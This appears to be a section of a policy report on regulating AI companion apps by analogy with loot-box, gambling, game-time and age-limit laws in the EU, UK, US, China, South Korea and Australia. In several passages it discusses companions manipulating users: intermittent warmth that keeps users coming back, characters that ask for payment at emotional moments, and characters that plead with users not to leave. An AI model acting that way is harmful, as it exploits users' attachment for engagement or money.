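In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission reached a settlement with the company behind *Genshin Impact* over its loot boxes, without addressing whether loot boxes are gambling. The agency alleged that the company misled players about the odds of winning rare prizes and hid the cost of those prizes behind several layers of virtual currency. The company agreed to pay $20 million, get a parent's consent before selling loot boxes to anyone under 16, disclose odds and exchange rates, and let players buy loot boxes directly with real money. The settlement binds only that company, but the same reasoning would apply equally to a companion app that hid its prices behind virtual currency.

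A Brazilian child-protection statute that took effect in March 2026 bans loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them. The ban is likely to affect one of the world's most active video game markets, according to The Star's *Video games in Europe face new restrictions on age, ‘loot boxes’* (2026). The statute defines loot boxes by two features, payment and unknown contents, so Brazilian courts do not have to decide whether the virtual items inside are worth money.

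Article 15 of the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would similarly restrict paid "variable reward systems", meaning virtual items that offer random rewards (Evans, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act would tighten rules on loot boxes*). These include loot boxes, prize wheels and card packs (Petrov, 2026, *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*). Companies could not offer them to minors. They could still sell them to adults, but would have to show the odds and let adults switch the whole system off. Article 16 would also ban selling minors advantages that help them win or progress.

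Article 14 covers virtual currencies. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes it as a duty on traders, so it should apply to companion apps that sell coins as well as to games. Traders would have to show the real-money value of anything priced in a currency that users buy, and keep that currency off by default for minors until a parent approves it.

The calculation ignores bulk discounts. Suppose an app sells 1,000 coins for €10, or 6,000 for €50. An outfit costing 1,000 coins would be priced at €10, even for a user who bought the larger bundle and effectively paid €8.33. In Mobilegamer.biz's *Supercell and King bosses warn EU’s Digital Fairness Act could hurt players* (2026), Ilkka Paananen, who runs the games company Supercell, objects that players buy coins at so many different prices that any euro figure is a guess. He is right that the figure will be too high for some buyers, but a slightly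 high price seems more useful than a number of coins to someone deciding whether to buy.

The industry has a stronger objection to the test for which games target minors. *EU’s draft Digital Fairness Act takes aim at loot boxes, virtual currencies* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026) reports that under the leaked draft, regulators could use a game's age rating as evidence, and minors would count as a significant part of the audience if they made up at least 25% of it. Since June 2026, PEGI, the European age-rating system, has rated games with paid random items 16 or higher. The system is legally enforceable in the UK and much of the EU (Osborne Clarke, 2026). Petrov points out that this is circular, because loot boxes give a game a PEGI 16 rating, and that rating could then place it among the games that may not sell loot boxes. A publisher would need an 18 rating to keep selling them.

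The 25% test would work poorly for assistants, because ChatGPT could have 200 million weekly users under 18 and still fall below the threshold. The rules also apply when a company is "aware with reasonable certainty" that a particular user is a minor. This second test would matter more for assistants, especially those whose providers already estimate users' ages.

Two European games trade bodies have called the restrictions "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", in a statement quoted by Mobilegamer.biz's *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (2026). A German association objects that the same bans would apply to 6-year-olds and 17-year-olds. That criticism is fair, because many parents would let an older teenager make these purchases. The consumer organisation BEUC had wanted stricter rules, and its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) called for a ban on paid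 loot boxes and premium currencies for everyone.

EU consumer authorities have already published principles that games should show real prices, but Chambers' *Time to riot* describes these as soft law that national authorities enforce inconsistently. The proposed Digital Fairness Act (DFA) would let the Commission investigate the largest cross-border cases itself. It has no exemption for licensed gambling, and Tupikova (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act Covers Gambling, European Lotteries Object* that Europe's lotteries want lawmakers to add one.

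### Limits on speed and stakes

Once a product counts as gambling, the regulator can also set rules for how it works, a power policymakers discuss less often in connection with games. Since October 2021, Great Britain's Gambling Commission has required each spin of an online slot game to last at least 2.5 seconds. It also banned autoplay, which let the game spin repeatedly without the player pressing anything, and celebratory sounds or images when a player wins back no more than the stake. In 2025 the government added maximum stakes of £5 per spin, or £2 for adults under 25.

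Together, the limits on stakes and spin speed restrict how fast someone can lose money. At 2.5 seconds and up to £5 per spin, a player can make 1,440 spins an hour and stake at most £7,200. If the game returns 96% of stakes on average, that player loses about £288 an hour. With a £2 limit, the loss is about £115 an hour. Neither rule limits how many hours someone plays.

The Gambling Commission's evaluation of the 2021 changes found that play had become less intense, with no evidence of harmful side effects. This is stronger evidence of an effect than there is so far for any loot box rule, although less intense play does not necessarily mean that fewer people have gambling problems. The Commission has since applied speed limits and an autoplay ban to other online casino games.

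Online casinos comply with Britain's slot limits largely because they need a licence, and they must test their games before releasing them. Belgium's regulator, by contrast, had to act against publishers around the world that had never applied to it for permission. No country licenses AI companions the way Britain licenses casinos, so legislators who copied the slot limits would lack the system that enforces them.

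Some of the numerical limits would also serve no purpose if applied to companions. Each spin of a slot machine costs money, so slower spins reduce losses, but a companion subscriber pays the same however quickly replies arrive. Judging by Chai's experiments, a short delay would barely reduce use, and a longer one would irritate every user, including someone in distress who needs an answer.

Rules on payments and notifications are easier to transfer to AI companions. Colorado General Assembly's *SB26 131* (2026), a sports betting law, limits customers to six deposits per gaming day and bars operators from sending push notifications that solicit bets or deposits. It also bans funding accounts by credit card, according to The Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis signs law imposing new limits on sports betting*. A state could similarly limit how many times a day someone may buy coins from a companion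 app, and bar notifications in which the companion asks the user to come back.

### How companion features fare under the gambling test

The table applies the three elements of gambling to features that companion apps have or could easily add. The last column lists what a regulator could count without judging the conversation.

| Feature | Payment per attempt | Chance | Prize worth money | What a regulator could count |
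|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra messages at a set price | Yes | No | No | Price and number of messages |
| Affection levels earned by chatting | No | Usually not | No | Levels and the activity that unlocks them |
| Daily streaks | No | No | No | Days and the penalty for missing one |
| Locked intimate content at a set price | Yes | No | No | Price in real money |
| Random gifts or characters bought with coins | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Price, odds and purchases per day |
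| Unpredictable warmth | No | Yes | No | Very little |

Only the random gift closely resembles a loot box. Belgium would probably treat it as gambling and Britain would not. Article 15 of the DFA should cover it if the gift counts as a virtual item. A random draw for extra messages could be gambling in Washington State, because extra messages extend a service. A company could avoid all these rules by selling the same gifts at fixed prices, and its users might be just as attached to the companion.

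Loot box rules are harder to apply to generated pictures. A user might spend coins to have the companion produce an intimate photo. The price is fixed, but the image model gives a different result each time, and a disappointed user may pay to try again, much as with a loot box. Yet the provider could not publish the odds, because it has no list of prizes. Legislators who copy loot box rules should decide whether to cover such images, because any definition based on paying for a random result might include every paid image generator, even those that designers use for work.

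Message limits can protect users as well as exploit them. A daily cap interrupts a long session, and banning caps would make companions more expensive to provide. Limits are worrying when the app asks for money at an emotional moment. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had to pay to make up with her AI boyfriend. A law could require the app to show the number of messages left and the price of more before the conversation begins, and forbid the character itself to ask for payment. Regulators could open the app to check that it shows this information, and run scripted conversations to check whether the character asks for payment.

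Unpredictable warmth is probably closest to what people fear when they compare companions to slot machines. A companion might be tender one day and distant the next, and the user might keep returning in hope of the tender version. Selecting for return visits could produce this pattern even if nobody designed it deliberately.

Users do not pay separately for each chance of affection or win anything of monetary value, so even Belgium's broad definition of gambling would be hard to apply. A regulator could send identical messages from fifty test accounts every day for two weeks and measure how much the warmth of the replies varied. It would then need to decide how much variation is acceptable, because a good companion should sound different when a user mentions a funeral than when they tell a joke. A rule requiring constant warmth would make companions affectionate all the time.

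There is also little evidence that unpredictability is the main problem. Kirk and colleagues tested only steady levels of warmth. The case against intermittent warmth still rests mostly on analogy with slot machines and laboratory animals. The analogy is plausible enough to justify an experiment, which a large provider could run.

### Rewards "at unpredictable intervals"

Legislators in New York and California have tried to restrict variable rewards in companion chatbots. New York's bill A6767 would require reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging increased engagement, according to *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation*. Its publisher, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that usually opposes broad technology regulation. California's SB 243 contained a similar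 clause, but legislators removed it before passing the bill in 2025.

Colorado's HB 1263 applies to minors and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1263* (2026), the bill as introduced, prohibited "points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals" when the operator intended them to increase engagement. The legislature's summary of the enacted version, Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), describes a ban on giving minors points or rewards to encourage engagement and does not mention intervals. Healthier Colorado (2026), a health advocacy group that supports the act, also reads it broadly, listing points, streaks, badges and rewards among the techniques that operators may not use to increase minors' engagement. But ITIF still describes the ban as one on unpredictable rewards.

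The two versions would have very different effects on companions. A streak that rises by one each day is predictable, and so is an affection level that unlocks after 500 messages. A ban limited to unpredictable rewards would allow both and prohibit a random bonus. A company could comply by giving the bonus every fifth message, as App A does, without reducing the total number of rewards. Read literally, "intervals" might not cover App B's hearts, which depend on the number of messages, not on time, though a court would probably read the word more broadly.

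The broader version closes these gaps and is easier to check, since an inspector only has to find points or rewards and ask what they are for. It would not cover a companion's unpredictable warmth unless a court treated affection as a reward, which would be a strained reading because the statute mentions rewards alongside points. Colorado restricts statements that simulate emotional dependence in a separate provision.

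Healthier Colorado (2026) puts the penalty at $1,000 per violation with no overall cap. If each child counted as one violation, an app that gave a prohibited reward to 50,000 children would owe $50 million. But these duties apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, so their reach depends on how well companies estimate age.

### The tutor's gold star

ITIF objects to banning rewards at unpredictable intervals mainly because some rewards are good for children. Its *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) contrasts an educational companion that celebrates an A on a test with a companion that becomes "sad" or "emotionally distant" when the child fails to log in every day. ITIF would rather give parents controls over such features, because a feature that harms one child may help another.

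The example shows that predictability is the wrong test. Praise for an unusually good essay can be excellent teaching, even though neither the child nor the tutor can predict when it will come. The sad companion is predictable because it responds the same way to every absence. The narrow wording could therefore discourage tutors from awarding surprise points for good work without restricting the companion's worse behaviour. Colorado's intent test would protect some tutors, but a tutoring company may well want both better essays and more frequent visits.

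A better rule would depend on what earns the reward. It would let a tutor reward a correct answer, a finished assignment or a book read away from the screen, but prohibit rewarding children for minutes spent, messages sent or streaks of consecutive days of use. Some teachers would regret losing streaks, which can help a child practise vocabulary every day, so legislators could let parents turn them on. Companies would try to relabel use as achievement, for example by setting an "assignment" to chat for twenty minutes, so the statute would have to prohibit rewards for tasks that consist mainly of using the product.

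Parental controls are a weaker substitute for the rule. A federal bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz would let parents disable a chatbot's rewards, which would help families who know about the option. But when the British games industry promised to obtain parents' consent for loot boxes, none of the leading games that researchers checked did so. In an earlier analysis, ITIF compared companions' rewards to loot boxes and called measures against reward systems much more reasonable than sweeping restrictions on companions. Turning rewards off by default and letting parents turn them on would preserve most of what ITIF wants without requiring every parent to find the setting.

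### What carries over to companions

The legal definition of gambling mostly does not apply to AI companions. In some countries it would cover a paid random gift, but not streaks, affection levels or warmth. Stretching it further would be a mistake, because a definition broad enough to treat affection as a prize would also cover many ordinary conversations. Rules on spending and on features that can be counted are more promising, though Belgium is a counterexample. Its regulator defined gambling broadly, and anyone could see the loot boxes by opening the games, yet most of the leading games still sold them.

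The comparison with China and the British slot limits suggests that a measurable rule works only when an authority checks compliance and companies face consequences for breaking it. The form of the rule also matters, because disclosing odds changed the behaviour of a minority of buyers, whereas limits on speed and stakes directly restrict how much a player can lose. A default cap on monthly purchases in companion apps would therefore probably achieve more than another notice about prices. It would not affect most subscribers and would protect the few who spend heavily on gifts and credits.

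A spending cap would do nothing for someone who pays $20 a month and talks to an AI companion for six hours a day. Limits on streaks and notifications might help a little. Rules borrowed from gambling would not address the person's attachment to the companion, because they were designed for people losing money.

App stores could make enforcement cheaper. Apple and Google review apps before release and process many of their payments, so a regulator could hold two companies responsible instead of pursuing thousands of publishers. Publishers often don't follow Apple's rule on disclosing odds, which shows that the stores won't necessarily check unless the law gives them a reason to. The Belgian case might have clarified whether existing EU law gives them one, but the settlement left the question open.

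## Limits on time and on age

A limit on hours would directly affect someone who talks to a companion for six hours a day. Governments have tried three kinds of restriction on games and feeds. A cap blocks use after a set amount of time or during certain hours. A reminder suggests that people stop, but they can ignore it. A minimum age bars everyone below it. All three control access without changing the product, so a child who gets past an age check finds the same feed, game or companion as before. They appeal to legislators partly because nobody has to define manipulation or dependence.

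### South Korea's night-time ban

From November 2011, South Korea barred companies from providing online computer games to children under 16 between midnight and 6 a.m. The government wanted to reduce gaming addiction and help children sleep. Because the curfew did not apply to 16-year-olds, researchers could compare them with slightly younger teenagers.

*Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys of about 244,000 adolescents between 2011 and 2015. It compared changes in the younger and older age groups, so that a trend among all teenagers would not look like an effect of the law. In 2012, daily internet use fell by 3.6 minutes more in the younger group. The difference was 3.2 minutes in 2013 and statistically indistinguishable from zero after that. The curfew did not change sleeping hours or internet addiction.

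A useful gain in sleep would very likely have shown up in a sample this large. The measure of use is less precise because it counts all time online, not just gaming after midnight. Girls and adolescents with low grades cut their use somewhat more and for longer, but the researchers still judged the overall effect too small to matter in practice.

Korea also had a selective version that let parents or children ask game companies to block play during certain hours. *게임 셧다운(shutdown)제 정책이 청소년의 게임사용시간에 미치는 효과 연구* found that neither version affected how long young people played.

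The government decided to abolish the curfew in 2021. Bahk reported in *The Korea Times* that officials accepted the curfew had no positive effect and had fallen behind changes in gaming. They promised families more choice instead. The curfew covered computer games, but many children had moved to phones. A curfew on companion apps could become outdated in the same way if children started talking to companions through toys or earphones.

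### China's playtime limits

China set much stricter limits. From November 2019, game companies had to limit under-18s to 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and lock them out overnight. Since September 2021, minors have been allowed to play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Players register with an official ID, and the game logs minors out when their time is up.

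Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, analysed 7.04 billion hours of play from the 11 weeks before and after China's 2019 playtime limits began. The data covered 2.4 billion player profiles in games built with Unity, a widely used development tool. Heavy play meant more than four hours a day on six days a week. The share of profiles with heavy play in a given week rose from 0.77% to 0.88%. Many countries without such limits had similar increases, so the limits probably didn't cause the rise. The 2021 rules brought no reduction either.

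However, the data contained no ages. Tencent, a large Chinese games company, has reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playtime on its games in September 2020. If minors made up a similar share of the heavy players in this study, ending all heavy play by children would have cut the overall rate of heavy play by only about 6%. The researchers had decided in advance to treat only a twofold change in the odds as meaningful, so they could have missed even a complete end to heavy play among children.

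Unity's data also come mainly from small developers. Tencent says it enforces the limits, and children shut out of its games may have moved to smaller ones that didn't enforce them. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge these gaps but still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation. Their results are good evidence that heavy play did not fall across this part of the market, but weak evidence about children's play.

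Wang's *Restricting Video Games in China* used a national survey that recorded ages to compare 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds before and after the 2021 limits. Among high school students, the limits reduced minors' internet use by about 56 minutes a day, or 21%. The share who played games at all fell by about 10 percentage points, from 58%.

Yet Wang found no measurable improvement in study time, exercise, health, grades or sleep. His estimates rely on self-reports from fewer than a thousand students in each of two surveys, both conducted during the pandemic. Still, the estimates suggest that strict limits can reduce use. About a third of minors got round the limits with a parent's account, but most remained restricted.

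A smaller study's results agree with this. Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Effect of online game policy on smartphone game play time*, followed 459 rural adolescents for a year after the limits began. Weekly playing time fell from 3.5 to 2.6 hours among those classed as addicted and from 2.7 to 2.4 hours among the rest. The study had no unrestricted comparison group, and people selected for extreme scores tend to score closer to average the next time, so some of the larger fall in the addicted group may have happened without the limits.

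China's limits may also have worked partly because they applied to whole groups of friends. The most popular games are team games, and Wang found that in boarding schools even 18-year-olds, whom the law did not restrict, were less likely to play daily. People can use a companion without their friends online, so a cap on companions would lack this advantage.

### Australia's minimum age

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from having accounts. The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, considers the law to cover Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty. Platforms that systematically fail to comply can be fined up to A$49.5 million, a maximum the government plans to double, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian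 under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

Platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted about 4.7 million accounts when the first figures came out, Social Media Today reports. That is more than two accounts for every Australian aged 10 to 15, so many were probably duplicates or dormant.

Surveys of children show a much smaller change. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) followed 803 children aged 10 to 15 from just before the law took effect to about three months after.

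| Children aged 10–15 | Before | Three months after |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging platforms at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online video games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Thought most children their age used social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |

About 13% of the children no longer had an account, but most of this group kept using at least one of the platforms without one. Most children reported little or no change in their well-being or offline activities. The share of parents who didn't know their child had used social media rose from 23% to 33%, which is worrying if it means children have begun to hide their use.

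The survey had no comparison group, because the law applies to everyone under 16 in the country. An independent study of 408 adolescents included some old enough to be exempt. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that more than 85% of under-16s in that study still used restricted platforms three months after the ban began. Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose among those over 16, so the law may have had a small effect that a before-and-after comparison would understate. Between 15% and 19% of adolescents reported using a fake account.

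Critics see these results as a failure of the policy. *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?* (Howell, 2026) calls the progress in the regulator's first compliance report remarkably modest. The regulator mainly blames the platforms. Of the children who still had accounts, half said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said an age check had got their age wrong. Only 7% had used a VPN, which hides a user's location.

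The regulator's explanation fits these answers better, but it doesn't show that a strictly enforced ban would work. Children have little reason to learn how to evade a check they never face, so the figure for VPNs would probably rise if platforms began checking everyone. The regulator is investigating five platforms, and the results will be better evidence about the policy than its first three months.

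Australia's ban on social media for children may be struck down before its effects are known. The country's High Court heard two constitutional challenges to it in November 2026. The Digital Freedom Project, a rights group, argues that the ban violates an implied freedom of political communication (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*). Reddit also raises privacy, and argues that it does not belong in the same category as the other platforms.

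None of the ten platforms is a companion app. The regulator found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, so there is no sign yet that the ban has pushed them towards companions. But this is a weak test because so few children stopped using social media.

### Age tiers in the UK and the EU

Other governments are following Australia before its results are in. The UK has announced its own ban for under-16s, as LaCasse notes in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*. The EU's proposed KIDS Act is more gradual. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, describes three tiers:

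- Children aged 3 to 12 could not use social media. They could watch child-friendly video services through an account that a parent controls, for up to one hour a day.
- Those aged 13 and 14 could have a "mini account" that a parent manages, with a limited number of contacts and the same one-hour cap.
- From 15, they could open their own accounts.

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* would also switch AI companions off by default for all minors. This default affects companions more than the tiers do, because the proposal ties its limits on children's accounts to social networks and video-sharing platforms. A 14-year-old could therefore be limited to one hour a day on a social network but have apparently unlimited time with a companion if someone switched it on. The default would do little if the child could reverse it with one tap. If only a parent could reverse it, it would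 work much like a minimum age of 18 for children whose parents never look at the setting.

Children can get around the daily cap, as they can China's, by using a parent's account. The cap also treats an hour of messages from school friends like an hour of strangers' videos. But the proposal makes a parent manage the account, which might reverse the loss of parental awareness seen in Australia if parents have the time and interest.

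### How age assurance works

A minimum age is only as good as the company's knowledge of who is below it. There are four main ways to find out:

1. The user states an age. This costs nothing and reveals little, but a child can lie.
2. The user shows proof, such as a passport or a bank record. This is accurate if the document belongs to the person showing it.
3. Software estimates the user's age from a photo or video of their face.
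4. Software infers the user's age from behaviour, such as when they are online and what they write about.

Estimating age from a face is least reliable close to the age limit. In a 2024 evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, a leading algorithm was wrong by about three years on average. Suppose a newer system is wrong by two years on average, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years. The table shows how many people would pass if the law set a minimum age of 16.

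| True age | Pass if the estimate must be at least 16 | Pass if the estimate must be at least 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 21% | 2% |
| 15 | 34% | 5% |
| 18 | 79% | 34% |
| 20 | 95% | 66% |

With the threshold at 16, about a third of 15-year-olds get in. Raising it to 19 keeps nearly all of them out, but two-thirds of 18-year-olds then have to prove their age another way, usually with a document. Children can also try again or ask an older sibling to sit in front of the camera. One Australian parent told the regulator that face recognition had judged both her children, aged 13 and 15, to be over 16.

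Opponents worry most about what happens to the data. LaCasse quotes CCIA Europe, a technology lobby group, as objecting that collecting identity documents and records linking children to their parents would create an attractive target for criminals. The group has a commercial interest in weaker rules, but consumer advocates are concerned too. The head of BEUC, which wants stronger protection for children, said age verification is not a "silver bullet" and raises serious privacy concerns.

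Checking users' ID is riskier for companions than for feeds. A leak that links a passport to a list of watched videos is embarrassing, but one that links it to a year of conversations about sex, illness or a failing marriage could ruin someone's life. Some adults would give up a companion rather than show ID, and people with the most to hide may also most need somewhere private to talk.

The Commission is preparing an open-source tool that could reduce this risk. A person would prove their age once to a trusted issuer, and the tool would then show websites only that they are old enough. The website would not learn their name, and the issuer need not learn which websites they visit. This is much better than sending a passport to every companion app, though it doesn't prevent a child from borrowing a parent's phone.

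### Predicting age from conversation

Makers of assistants can also estimate age from conversations, because users tell a chatbot far more about themselves than they tell a feed. A child may mention a teacher, a bedtime or a maths test. OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The system uses signals such as account age and the times of day when the person is active, and it applies the settings for under-18s when the prediction is uncertain. Adults wrongly given those settings can verify their age, for example with a selfie.

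Software that estimates age requires no action from most users, but even small error rates affect many people. Suppose a hypothetical assistant has 100 million users, 10% of them minors. If its software correctly identifies 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults, it restricts 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults. A third of the restricted users are then adults, and a million minors still have full access.

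An age check that mistakes an adult for a minor is a small nuisance to someone who uses the assistant to write emails, but for someone in a romantic relationship with it, the mistake could change their partner's behaviour overnight. Companies should therefore give people a quick way to appeal and keep their chat history intact until the appeal is decided.

Predicting age also requires the company to analyse users' behaviour, which some will find more intrusive than a single age check. It may also give the company legal duties it would otherwise avoid. California's companion law, SB 243, applies its extra protections for minors only when the operator knows that the user is a minor, according to Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*. A company that never tries to learn its users' ages can more easily say that it didn't know. Legislators could remove this advantage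 by requiring companies to make a reasonable effort to find out which users are minors.

### Reminders and AI notices

New York and California both require companion providers to interrupt long conversations. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires providers to tell users of any age that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires providers to remind known minors, by default at least every three hours, to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Providers must notify adults in California only if a reasonable person would otherwise think they were talking to a human.

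SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet social or emotional needs, but not those used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general-purpose assistant that also serves as a confidant could therefore be covered, although Perkins Coie warns that the distinction between covered and excluded chatbots will not always be clear. Compliance is easy to check with a test account, and users can sue operators that break the law.

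A second notice after three hours, though, would never reach someone who spends the reported Character.AI average of 93 minutes a day, or a 13-year-old who confides in a chatbot for twenty minutes every night. Someone who talks for six hours a day in half-hour sessions might not see one either, depending on when the company decides one interaction ends and another begins. Legislators who want to reach heavy users should base the notices on total minutes per day.

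The case for reminders is that they are inexpensive, harmless to most people and easy to withdraw. A pause can help someone who has lost track of time, especially in a product where each reply prompts another. A reminder that the companion is an AI can help a young child or an adult with dementia, who may be unsure what they are talking to. Parents can also point to the notice when they discuss the companion with their child.

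However, telling users to take a break is different from telling them that a companion is not human, which is meant to correct a mistake that few users make. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) cites research showing that people typically know a companion is artificial and still find the conversations meaningful.

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that such notices could do harm. Some people confide in a chatbot because no human will judge them, so a reminder might encourage them to reveal more. For isolated users, it might mainly emphasise that they have nobody else to talk to. Their argument draws on related research, not a trial of the notices, so it gives legislators a reason to test the notices before requiring them more often, but a weaker reason to repeal them.

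A provider could easily run a trial that randomly assigned adult users to a reminder that they are talking to an AI, a suggestion to take a break, or no notice. It could then measure how long they continued, how they felt and whether they contacted anyone else that evening. The suggestion to take a break seems more promising, because it doesn't depend on users being confused about whether they are talking to an AI. It could also include specific information, such as the time.

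If the app suggests a break and the companion character then begs the user to stay, the plea may well influence the user more than the suggestion. A law that requires such reminders should therefore forbid the character to argue with or mock them.

### Capping time with a companion

A hard cap on companion use would be more forceful than a reminder. It might also be harder to evade than a cap on games, because a companion on a second account would lack the shared history that users are attached to. But that attachment would also make the cap unpleasant, because it would cut people off from something they can't replace.

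Hours of use are also a poor measure of the problem. The housebound man with multiple sclerosis would lose most of his company under a two-hour cap, while the 13-year-old who has stopped confiding in people would be well below it. A limit that adults set for themselves, and can raise only after a day's delay, would help those who want to cut down without restricting everyone else.

A compulsory cap is easier to defend for children, but China's experience suggests the benefits may be modest. Minors there spent less time online, with no measurable gain in sleep, study or health. A cap on AI companions might do more good if it freed time for friends, which companions may displace, but nobody has tested this. On a general-purpose assistant, the cap would also have to apply to companionship but not homework. Any cap needs an exception for crises, so that the app does not cut off a child who has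 just mentioned suicide.

### Closing companions to minors

Character.AI has already tried the strictest option, barring under-18s from open-ended chat. After lawsuits over harm to young users, including one over the suicide of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, it announced in October 2025 that the ban would take effect by 25 November. Until then, it limited minors to two hours of chat a day and said it would lower that limit. They could still use other features, such as making stories with characters.

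A ban like this avoids the need to write rules for every harmful reply, but it also removes whatever good the product did. Fraser and colleagues note that companions often add to human relationships rather than replace them, and can support people during stress or loss. They argue that age limits and content filters work best alongside measures against unhealthy relationships and ways to hold providers accountable. They think Australia's separate online safety code for chatbots is strong on these restrictions and on accountability, but should do more about harmful relationships. Age limits don't protect adults, or children who get around them.

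Some critics would leave the decision to families. *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family* (Mullin, 2026), written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, objects to a US Senate bill that would impose federally prescribed parental controls on teenagers' use of AI. The objection is strongest for older teenagers who use an assistant to study or to ask questions they can't ask at home. It is weaker for an app that offers a 12-year-old a romantic partner, because few families would want the option of allowing it.

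When an app closes to minors, many of them will go elsewhere. Most American teenagers already use ChatGPT, and switching to it might make some of them safer, because general-purpose chatbots did better than dedicated companions in the test of health emergencies that JCOTS cites. Teenagers who want romance or role-play may find a small app that doesn't check ages, or run a freely available model on their own computer, where no provider can enforce an age limit. Regulators should therefore survey where young people go, as Australia did for social media, as well as counting the accounts removed.

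The closure itself can also hurt users. Replika's removal of erotic roleplay hurt some adults, and teenagers may have fewer people to turn to. The trial in which people gave up ChatGPT for two weeks is more encouraging, but most participants had used it for work and all of them knew they would get it back. Its results may not apply to teenagers, especially those who have told only a companion about self-harm.

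A law that sets a minimum age for companions should therefore also specify how existing relationships end. Character.AI gave users a few weeks' notice and gradually lowered their time limit, which is a reasonable start. Providers could also let users keep a copy of their conversations, prevent the character from pleading in its last messages, and offer human support to those who have discussed suicide or abuse. They can identify the heaviest users from their records and should contact them before the closure date, while there is still time to help them find someone else to talk to.

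## Age-appropriate design

A design code requires companies to change their product for children rather than bar those under a minimum age. A 14-year-old, for example, keeps her account, but strangers can't see it and the next video doesn't start automatically. Companies comply mostly by changing default settings and how they handle children's data.

The best-known example is the UK's Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code. Parliament required the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, to write it. The code came into force in September 2020, and companies had until September 2021 to conform.

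### How the UK code works

The ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022) contains 15 standards for applying existing data protection law to children. The ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they decide whether a company has broken that law, so a company that ignores the code will find it harder to defend itself. A serious breach of the underlying law can bring a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

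The code covers online services "likely to be accessed by children", meaning anyone under 18. The ICO interprets "likely" as more probable than not, whoever the service is aimed at. It originally advised adult-only services to focus on keeping children out, but later clarified that the code can cover them too, according to the ICO's *Children's code research*. This test suits AI companions because it doesn't depend on how a company markets its chatbot. The test should cover both ChatGPT and Replika if children are likely to use both.

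Oddly, the code excludes services that specifically offer counselling to children but covers general wellbeing apps. A chatbot sold as a counsellor for teenagers might therefore fall outside the code, while one sold as a supportive friend would not. Data protection law would still apply to both.

The first standard is the best-interests test, which comes from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. Companies must make the child's best interests a primary consideration in design. These interests include safety, emotional development, identity and freedom to associate with others. Companies may still pursue profit, but the ICO thinks commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh a child's right to privacy. The test is hard to apply because it concerns what is best for an individual child, while a company designs for millions. For example, a late-night chat may help one child through a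 bad week but keep another awake when she needs sleep.

Five other standards matter most for companions:

- **Detrimental use of data:** companies must not use children's data in ways shown to harm their wellbeing, or against official advice.
- **Default settings:** settings must start at high privacy unless the company can show a compelling reason for something else.
- **Data minimisation:** companies may collect and keep only the data they need for the parts of the service that a child is actively and knowingly using.
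- **Profiling:** features that analyse personal data to predict things such as a child's interests or behaviour must be off by default, again unless there is a compelling reason.
- **Nudge techniques:** companies must not steer children towards giving unnecessary data or weakening their privacy settings.

The ICO deals with nudges to keep using a product under its detrimental use standard, not its nudge standard. It warns that features which use personal data to make leaving difficult are likely to be unfair, and so unlawful. It tells companies to offer a neutral choice about whether to continue, without suggesting that the child will lose out by stopping, and to avoid autoplay that relies on the child's data. But an endless feed that showed every child the same videos in the same order might not breach this standard, because it would not use personal data to hold their attention.

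Before launch, companies must also assess the risks to children, including compulsive use, excessive screen time and poor sleep. If a company finds a high risk that it isn't reducing, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. The ICO recommends publishing the assessment but doesn't require it, so outsiders often can't check how seriously a company took it.

### What companies changed

In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, Wood (2024) counted 128 changes to children's privacy and safety that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017. The study came from a research centre run by the London School of Economics and the 5Rights Foundation, a charity that campaigned for the code. The most changes, 42, came in 2021, when companies had to start conforming to the code. Of the 128 changes, 63 altered defaults, 37 added tools such as parental controls, and the rest provided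 information or support.

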